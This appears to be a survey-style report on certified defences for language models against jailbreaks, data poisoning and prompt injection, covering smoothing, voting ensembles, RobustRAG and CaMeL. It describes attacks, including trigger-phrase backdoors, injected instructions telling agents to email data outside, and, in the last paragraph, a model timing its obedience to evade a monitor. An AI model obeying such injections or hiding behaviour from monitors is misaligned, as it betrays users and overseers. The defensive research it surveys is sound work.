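Chen and colleagues describe erase-and-check, one of two early certified defences for chatbots from 2023. It deletes tokens from the prompt and treats the whole prompt as harmful if a filter flags any shortened version. If an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to a request, erasing tokens one at a time from the end must eventually restore the original request. The filter therefore needs only 21 checks, and the defence is certain to block the attack if the filter flags the original request.

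The number of checks grows very quickly if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. A prompt of 40 tokens has about 600 billion versions with up to 20 tokens erased. The method can also block harmless requests. For example, "How do I build a bomb disposal robot?" looks dangerous once the program erases the last two words.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) smooths the chatbot itself. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and collects the chatbot's replies. A judge decides which replies are harmful, and SmoothLLM returns a reply that matches the majority verdict.

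The guarantee rests on an assumption they call k-instability. It holds if an attack that adds a string of characters to a request works when fewer than k of those characters change, and fails when k or more do. If α is the probability that a random copy changes at least k of them, a vote among N copies blocks the attack with probability

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 to N.

With α = 0.8 and ten copies, this is 99.4%.

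Robey and colleagues found some support for the assumption. On two open models, randomly changing 10% of the characters in such strings reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%. But the attack that produced those strings wasn't designed to make them withstand typos. When Chen and colleagues attacked the model and SmoothLLM together, 32% to 38% of attempts succeeded. A request reworded in plain English would usually survive a few typos too.

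Later work loosens the assumption without removing it. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes that an attack may still work with a small probability ε after k changes, and fits a curve to measured success rates. This is more realistic, but the result still depends on the attacks used in the fit, and the tests used only models with seven billion parameters. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general and proposes a new defence that works on closed models through queries alone.

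### How large are the certified radii?

Chen and colleagues, whose attacks broke nearly every deterministic defence they tried, also calculated certificates for randomized defences. To make detectors, they instructed four chat models to label requests as safe or unsafe. They used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. They either hid tokens or replaced them with random ones, in both cases with a probability of 0.1 per token. Another model repaired the text before the detector read it. The table shows the average certified radius in tokens.

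| Detector | Hidden tokens | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

Hiding only 10% of the tokens can't certify anything under a majority vote, because a single replaced token stays visible in 90% of the copies. Chen and colleagues get a positive radius by using a much lower threshold. Their smoothed detector flags a request if at least 0.0046% of its copies look harmful, or about one in 22,000. A request has a radius of two if the detector flags slightly more than 99% of its copies, because at least one of two replaced tokens is visible in 1 − 0.1² = 99% of them. Raising the threshold to 1% reduced the average radius for hidden tokens from 1.64 to 0.89 across three of the detectors, and a threshold of 10% reduced it to zero.

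A threshold this low could cause many false alarms. Chen and colleagues chose it by testing 100,000 copies of each prompt in a harmless set. If the detector flags none of a prompt's copies, the flag rate for that prompt is at most 0.0046% with 99% confidence. They did not check the threshold on a separate set of harmless prompts, so the false-alarm rate in real use is unknown. The detector would also be slow, because a request right at the threshold would need about 65,000 copies for a 95% chance of even one flag.

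A second experiment covered text added after the request. The program left the first ten tokens unchanged, appended padding, and hid or replaced a quarter of all the tokens after the first ten. The average radius for Llama-3-8B was 6.57 tokens with hiding and 6.41 with random replacement. The radius counts replaced tokens within the padded text, so it doesn't certify protection against an attacker who appends any six tokens. The attacks in the same paper added 20 tokens, about three times the average radius.

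Larger radii are possible in this setting but can be meaningless. If the program hides everything after the first ten tokens, the radius is infinite because the rest of the prompt cannot affect the detector's output.

The certified radius for short requests is small partly because replacing a few tokens may make a request harmless. Chen and colleagues estimated that an attacker could replace an average of 2.12 tokens before a request might lose its harmful meaning. A detector that kept flagging after more changes than that could be flagging harmless text. On longer prompts, the certified radius falls short of this estimate. When they repeated each request five times, the estimate rose to 14.6 tokens, but the certified radius for random replacement at a rate of 25% reached only 6.62.

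More computing power wouldn't close this gap. Chen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be certified from the smoothed score alone, because some detector with the same score would fail just beyond it. A better certificate would have to use other facts about the model, such as a Lipschitz bound. Computing their full set of certificates already took about two weeks on eight Nvidia H800 GPUs.

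### Training a model to read partial prompts

Hiding tokens makes prompts hard to understand, so one remedy is to train the model on incomplete prompts. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes Llama-3-8B this way. The method keeps the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the system instructions, and shows the model a random share of the user's tokens. It then takes a majority vote over the model's responses to many such copies, using 100,000 copies for certification.

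With 70% of the tokens visible, the success rate of a gradient-based attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The success rates of two other attacks fell from about 70% to 0.8% and 1.5%. Accuracy on harmless prompts was 94.1%, compared with 96.5% for the original model and 74.3% for SmoothLLM.

Cheng and colleagues also report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens for these settings, but this can't be right. If 70% of the tokens are visible in each copy, a single replaced token appears in 70% of the copies. In the worst case it changes the answer in all of those copies, which is enough to change the majority vote, so the certified radius is zero.

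The error is in the last step of the proof. Let ρ be the probability that a copy shows none of the replaced tokens. The proof correctly shows that the gap between the vote shares of the top two answers must exceed 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem states the condition as 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by 1. Even the mistaken condition would allow at most seven tokens with 100,000 samples. The table compares the reported median radius with the most that a correct proof could give. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which guessing gives a score of 25%.

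| Visible tokens | MMLU accuracy | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 68.3% | 1 | 0 |

The attack tests, which don't depend on the proof, are evidence that combining training on partial prompts with voting makes known attacks much harder, including those that rewrite the whole prompt. But as with other randomised defences, such tests may overstate the protection.

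### What happens over a whole conversation?

An attacker who fails once can try again in the next message, or build up to a request gradually. Suppose a model is guaranteed to stay safe with a probability of at least 0.95 in each turn, whatever the attacker writes and whatever came earlier in the conversation. The guaranteed probability of staying safe throughout is then 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, over ten turns, 0.36 over 20 turns and 0.08 over 50. Keeping it at 0.90 over ten turns would require 0.99 per turn.

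Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, prove that the bound from this multiplication can't be improved without further assumptions, because the product is exactly the chance of staying safe when every turn fails independently with the same probability. They get a better bound by assuming that conversations have structure. They sort conversations into a few groups by similarity, and bound the probability of staying safe within a group separately from that of staying safe while moving between groups. They also estimate how often a turn leaves the conversation about as far from being unsafe as it was before.

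| Model | Turns | Simple product | Their bound | Safe in a test with gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B | 5 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 22% |

The formal claim covers an attacker who changes at most five characters in each message. The theorem requires the lowest probability of a safe reply over all such changes and every safe state of the conversation. Liu and colleagues estimated this by drawing 100 random alterations per group and counting the safe replies, which gives the average over random typos instead of the worst case. If one alteration in a thousand caused an unsafe reply, a sample of 100 would miss it about 90% of the time, but an attacker who found it could use it in every conversation.

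The masking certificate also starts from an average, but it subtracts 1 − β^d to allow for the worst change. The experiments on conversations make no such correction, and they also estimate the other parameters from random samples. The 100 samples can't represent every state a conversation might reach, particularly since the groups come from 500 harmless conversations. The theorem remains valid, but the numbers in the table are estimates, not certificates. Every model did better in the attack tests than its bound, which is encouraging but doesn't establish a worst-case guarantee.

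### Rewording, role play and long contexts

A certified radius counts how many positions in a prompt hold a different token. Rewording "How do I pick a lock?" as "I'm locked out. What would a locksmith do?" keeps the purpose but changes almost every token. Even adding one word at the start shifts every later token to a new position.

Most known attacks make these larger changes. Of the 34 that Xu and colleagues list, 23 work on the whole prompt, 8 on individual tokens and 3 on both. The attacks on whole prompts include role play, persuasion and conversations that escalate over several turns. Many of them need only ordinary access to a chatbot, and Xu and colleagues note that they take less computation than searching for individual tokens.

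Smoothing can make a model more vulnerable to such attacks. Chen and colleagues tested an attack that uses a long, natural-looking prompt. Vicuna-7B resisted it 66% of the time without a defence, 30% when smoothing hid tokens and 16% when it replaced them at random.

Long contexts also make a majority vote harder to certify. Suppose an attacker controls 10,000 of the million tokens that DeepSeek-V4-Pro can read, perhaps in a long document. Certifying the vote against this attacker requires β^10,000 to exceed 0.5, so β must be at least 0.99993. That leaves only about 70 of the million tokens visible, too few for most tasks. When the untrusted text comes as separate documents, voting over documents can work better.

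The proof does not extend to smoothing over rewordings, where another model paraphrases the prompt many times, because it requires the probability that two prompts lead to exactly the same altered copy. This probability is β^d for hidden tokens but unknown for paraphrases, and an attacker could look for a prompt whose paraphrases never coincide with those of the original.

### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

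A statistical certificate bounds how often a model fails on prompts from a stated distribution, but does not cover the worst case. The developer draws prompts independently from that distribution, runs the model on each and counts the failures. If the model gives no harmful replies to 1,000 prompts, its failure rate on that distribution is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Developers usually calculate such limits with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which also works when there are some failures.

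Randomized smoothing also uses sampling, but the program makes the random choices, so the proof covers every change the attacker is permitted to make. A statistical certificate is instead based on a random sample of prompts. It can be correct even if one prompt in a billion makes the model fail, and an attacker can use that prompt every time.

In return, the distribution can include rewording, role play, long documents and whole conversations, as long as the developer can sample them. The computation required is also modest. Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, with replies of 500 tokens, takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Certifying a single prompt with a million copies takes more than 600 times as many.

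*Lumos* (2025) applies this approach to jailbreaks, drawing 50 at random for each harmful request. For three of ten requests, the probability that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, would respond safely was at most 0.21. For the other seven, the lower bounds on this probability ranged from 0.54 to 0.79 and the upper bounds were all 1. With 50 samples, the method can therefore prove that a model is unsafe on a distribution, but not that it is very safe.

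Rare failures are hard to measure by sampling alone. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if none of the sampled replies is harmful, the lower bound on the probability of harm is zero, so the developer can't tell a rare failure from none. *BEAVER* avoids part of this problem because its bounds for each sampled prompt hold with certainty, so it needs a Clopper–Pearson interval only for the share of prompts that are risky. In a test of whether five models would reveal email addresses from the Enron collection, the intervals overlapped, so the test could not show that any model leaked less than another.

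Choosing a defence and certifying it on the same data requires a correction for the number of candidates tried. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) deals with safety filters made by giving a language model written instructions. If a developer tries 20 sets of instructions and keeps the one with the fewest errors, that set may only have been lucky. The method divides the permitted probability of a wrong certificate by the number of candidates and rejects every candidate that fails the stricter test. To certify a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, a single candidate would have to catch all of 299 harmful prompts, while each of 20 candidates would have to catch all of 597. The certificate applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the test data, so a new style of attack could raise the miss rate even if the original calculation was correct.

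## Can guarantees cover poisoned training data and untrusted documents?

Guarantees can cover both poisoned training data and untrusted documents, but proofs about training data hold only against small amounts of poison. For pretraining, no practical method gives a guarantee against 250 malicious documents, which were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in every model size tested in a 2025 study. Guarantees about the documents a deployed model reads are more practical, because developers can build them into the software around the model.

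### Separate models that vote

Data poisoning means planting training examples to change what a model learns. *Robustness certificates* against it usually rely on a method from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). The developer splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each shard and lets the models vote on every answer. A hash of each example's content determines its shard, so adding one example doesn't move any of the others. If training is also deterministic, each poisoned example can affect only one model's vote.

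Suppose 35 of 50 models classify a request as harmful and 15 classify it as harmless. In the worst case, each poisoned example switches one vote from "harmful" to "harmless", which reduces the lead of 20 by two. The certificate covers nine poisoned examples, which would leave the vote at 26 to 24, because a tenth would produce a tie. A guarantee against k poisoned examples requires a lead of at least 2k + 1. Editing an example can count as two changes, because the edited version may land in a different shard.

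The developer doesn't need clean data to use this rule. If the training set contains at most nine planted examples, a vote of 35 to 15 must have the same winner as it would have had without them. This is true even if the request contains the attacker's secret trigger phrase.

More shards allow larger certificates but leave each model with less to learn from. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. Voting comes within a constant factor of that limit. Something a model can learn from few examples is therefore easier to protect.

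### Why splitting doesn't suit pretraining

Splitting DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens 50 ways would leave 660 billion for each model, or 13 per active parameter instead of about 670. Training each model on one pass over its shard would take no more total computation than the original run, but the models would be much weaker. Repeating each shard 50 times, so that every model trains on 33 trillion tokens, would take 4.9 × 10²⁶ operations in total, 50 times as many as DeepSeek used. Every answer would then need all 50 models, whose 80 trillion parameters take up 160 TB at two bytes each.

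Splitting the data takes much less compute and storage for fine-tuning than for pretraining. All 50 models can start from the same pretrained model and train only small LoRA matrices, so the developer stores the large weights once. Each answer still takes 50 runs of the model. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data, so a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off) in the shared pretrained model could sway all 50 votes at once.

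### Certifying sentences and tool calls

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so a certificate that no word will change is often stricter than necessary. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore separates two properties. Stability means that poisoning can't change the output, which matters for the quantities in a chemistry procedure. Validity means that poisoning can't produce a particular harmful output, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

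Suppose 50 models vote on an assistant's next action. Twenty vote to read the calendar, 18 to search the email and two to delete files, and the other ten votes are scattered. The leader is only two votes ahead, so the stability certificate doesn't cover even one poisoned example. But to make deletion win, an attacker has to lift it above both leading options. That takes 12 changed votes, which leave deletion with 14 and the leaders with 13 each, so the validity certificate covers 11 poisoned examples.

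Ghitu and Wicker's printed formula for this calculation contains an error. It gives the harmful option's final number of votes, here 14, instead of the number of votes that have to change, here 12. The two numbers agree only if the harmful option starts with no votes.

Longer outputs are harder to certify because each token affects the ones after it. One method has the models vote on every token, and the certificate for the whole text is the smallest certificate among its tokens. Every model then has to wait for the others before generating the next token. Alternatively, each model can write a phrase on its own, for example five tokens long, and vote for the whole phrase. This cuts the computation for validity certificates by a factor of five, but the votes may be split among slightly different wordings.

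In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on each shard and certified that the assistant would not call a different tool.

| | LoRA in all layers | LoRA in the last three layers | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool | 67% | 54% | 40% |
| Poisoned examples needed to change the median answer | at least 249 | at least 163 | – |
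| Time per answer on one GPU | 150 seconds | about 25 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

If the program uses the printed formula, the figure of 249 should still be nearly right, because it requires almost all the models to agree, but the 163 could be much too high. The certificates also cover wrong answers, and the better ensemble chose the wrong tool a third of the time. Running the models in parallel would bring the delay back to about 0.3 seconds but would require far more hardware.

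The certificates for preference data were weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of each of three models with one to four billion parameters. With the best voting method, one poisoned comparison could not change the first eight tokens of an answer, on average. With nine poisoned comparisons, that average fell to about one token. The validity guarantee covered more tokens, 20 to 25 with one poisoned comparison and eight or nine with nine poisoned comparisons.

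Voting also helped against far more poison than the certificates cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make a model mention a chosen topic after a trigger, the attack that worked best on a single model succeeded 48.9% of the time, compared with 5.7% against 20 voting models.

### The protection that comes with private training

Training a model with DP gives it some protection against poisoning without a separate defence. With ε = 2, one poisoned sequence can raise the probability that the model learns a backdoor from p to at most 7.4p + δ, and the group privacy formula extends this limit to several sequences. The table uses VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a one-in-a-billion chance that the backdoor would appear without the attack.

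| Poisoned sequences | Largest factor, apart from δ | Highest possible chance of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.5 in a billion |
| 5 | 22,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 10 | 485 million | 49% |
| 250 | 10²¹⁷ | no limit |

Unlike voting, this guarantee requires only one model, and it covers every possible outcome at once. But it is useful only for outcomes that would otherwise be very unlikely, and developers can rarely calculate how unlikely they are. If a clean model would give a harmful reply 1% of the time, a single poisoned sequence could raise that to 7.4%, and three could raise it to nearly 100%.

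### What is the bound worth against 250 documents?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow. Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack. For the study, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens per parameter and the rest on about 10 or 40. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

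The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

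Against 250 poisoned documents, the DP guarantee with ε = 2 provides no useful protection. The guarantee is slightly weaker than the last row of the table shows, because the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and would fill at least 410 of VaultGemma's sequences. To limit the combined factor for 250 documents to 7.4, a developer would need ε = 0.008 for each document.

The formula is pessimistic, but a direct estimate from VaultGemma's settings also gives an ε well above 100 for 410 sequences. If all the sequences' contributions, roughly four each, pushed the model in the same direction, their combined push could be nearly nine times the standard deviation of the accumulated noise in that direction, so the noise would not reliably hide them.

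Private training might still stop the attack in practice. In the fine-tuning tests, it kept models from reproducing planted email addresses and phone numbers even where the formula gave no useful limit. Nobody seems to have tried the 250-document attack on a privately pretrained model.

Voting doesn't solve the problem for pretraining either. A certificate against 250 added documents requires a lead of 501 votes, so 501 models would be enough only if they all agreed. Splitting DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens among them would give each model only 66 billion.

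Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex backdoor might take more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, and they didn't test whether theirs would survive realistic safety training. A trillion-parameter model would be about 77 times the size of the largest model they tested. Still, a guarantee that fails at 250 documents is a poor basis for trusting a model trained on text that anyone can publish.

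### Answering from each document separately

Attackers can also target the text given to a trained model. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. One false or malicious passage can change the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which applies the voting idea to these passages.

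Suppose a user asks for the highest mountain and the search returns ten passages, one of them malicious. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately. A program extracts the keywords from the ten answers, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that occur in at least two answers. It keeps "Everest" but drops "Fuji", which only the malicious passage supports. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

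To certify a question, a program works out every set of keywords that an attacker could leave after filtering, runs the model on each set and checks whether all the answers are correct. This requires knowing the correct answer, so it measures the method's reliability on test questions and can't certify a live answer. For multiple-choice questions, a majority vote is enough.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B when an attacker controls one of ten passages. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly whatever that passage contains. Another language model scored the biographies on a scale of 0 to 100.

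| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| News questions, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Writing biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The highest certified accuracy on short-answer news questions was 38%, with Mistral-7B. These figures are rough because each is based on 100 questions, or 50 for biographies. Actual attacks did less damage than the certified worst case. A prompt injection, which hides instructions in a passage, cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on these news questions to 5% with ordinary RAG, while RobustRAG kept it at 72%.

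RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. It can't help if malicious passages outnumber the useful ones, and in the tests certified accuracy fell to zero when half the passages were malicious. It is also poorly suited to questions that require combining facts from several passages, because the model reads each passage separately.

Later methods change what the guarantee covers. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gives more weight to documents ranked as more reliable, and its guarantee holds with high probability. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoid the repeated model runs in *PRA-RAG* by choosing a group of passages whose embeddings are close to those of most other groups. They prove a limit on how far poisoned passages can shift the resulting embedding. This limit doesn't guarantee the answer, because a small shift might still change what the model writes.

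### Keeping untrusted text away from the controls

An agent, a model that can use tools such as email, has more to lose from a prompt injection than a wrong answer. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its three parts:

- A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. It never sees untrusted text.
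- A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts or summarizes information, but has no access to tools.
- An interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these labels against security policies before a tool call.

If a user asks for a summary of meeting notes to be sent to Julie, the program reads the notes, has the quarantined model summarize them and emails the summary to Julie. An instruction in the notes to send a copy to a stranger can't add a second email, because the program is already written. It could still make the summary false. If the program took Julie's address from the notes, the instruction could also change that address, and only a security policy would stop the email.

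Fixing the program in advance makes some tasks impossible. An agent may discover only after opening a file that it needs another one, and CaMeL can't add that step unless the planning model anticipated it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found a larger loss on AssetOpsBench, where several agents work together on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

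### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

Incomplete policies leave a serious gap in protection against attacks on data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that imitate the markers between data fields, so that the quarantined model extracts the wrong value. CaMeL reduced their success rate from 49.1% to 25.0% without policies, and only to 23.1% with ordinary policies. Strict tracking stopped all of them, but writing complete policies is much harder for real systems than for a benchmark.

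Strict tracking matters because a value can reveal information without containing it. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a private document mentions an illness. If the document doesn't, the program leaves the variable unchanged, and a simple tracker still labels it as safe to share. But anyone who sees "no" can infer that the document doesn't mention an illness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this gap in CaMeL's tracking and notes that FIDES, a similar design, deliberately doesn't track information revealed through such choices.

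The guarantee can also fail when agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants, and hid text in the database telling the agents to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and sent the email. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 attempts per model and setting.

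| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark, but those attacks were fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

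CaMeL is also designed for a trusted user, so it offers no protection against someone who asks the agent for something harmful. Certificates for safety detectors address that problem.

### Machine-checked proofs for agents

Some guarantees for agents now have computer-checked proofs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with an imaginary version that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it reveals nothing to an attacker that the imaginary one wouldn't. This definition therefore still allows an assistant to send its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, if that is its job.

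The main theorem concerns a "fence". Before the agent reads any untrusted text, the fence permanently removes every tool that an injection could misuse. Any plan with a fence is secure in this sense, provided that each injection triggers a single tool call and the times at which the model follows injections are fixed in advance. However, the agent can't read an email and then reply to it if sending is one of the removed tools.

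Asking the user for approval keeps the tool available but is easy to get wrong. Suppose Alice approves a reply and the system then permits the next email, whatever it contains. An attacker can use an injected instruction to send her private data before the reply. If the system permits only the exact text she approved, the attacker can't send anything else. Even then, someone who sees exactly when the email leaves may learn whether the private data matched the approved text.

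Dongol's proofs don't cover groups of agents, agents that choose each action as they go, or attacks that cause harm without leaking data. The proofs also exclude tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

### Does model size matter?

These system-level guarantees don't weaken as the model grows. RobustRAG limits how many answers a malicious passage can affect, and CaMeL's interpreter enforces the same program whether the model has a billion parameters or a trillion. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL treats the model as a black box, so developers can use it without access to the weights. Better models can also make the guarantees more useful. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the loss in task success tended to be smaller for stronger models.

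Dongol's theorem doesn't cover a model that decides when to obey an injection based on a secret or the monitor's responses. A more capable model might be better at passing information this way, so a developer would need to rule out this behaviour separately.
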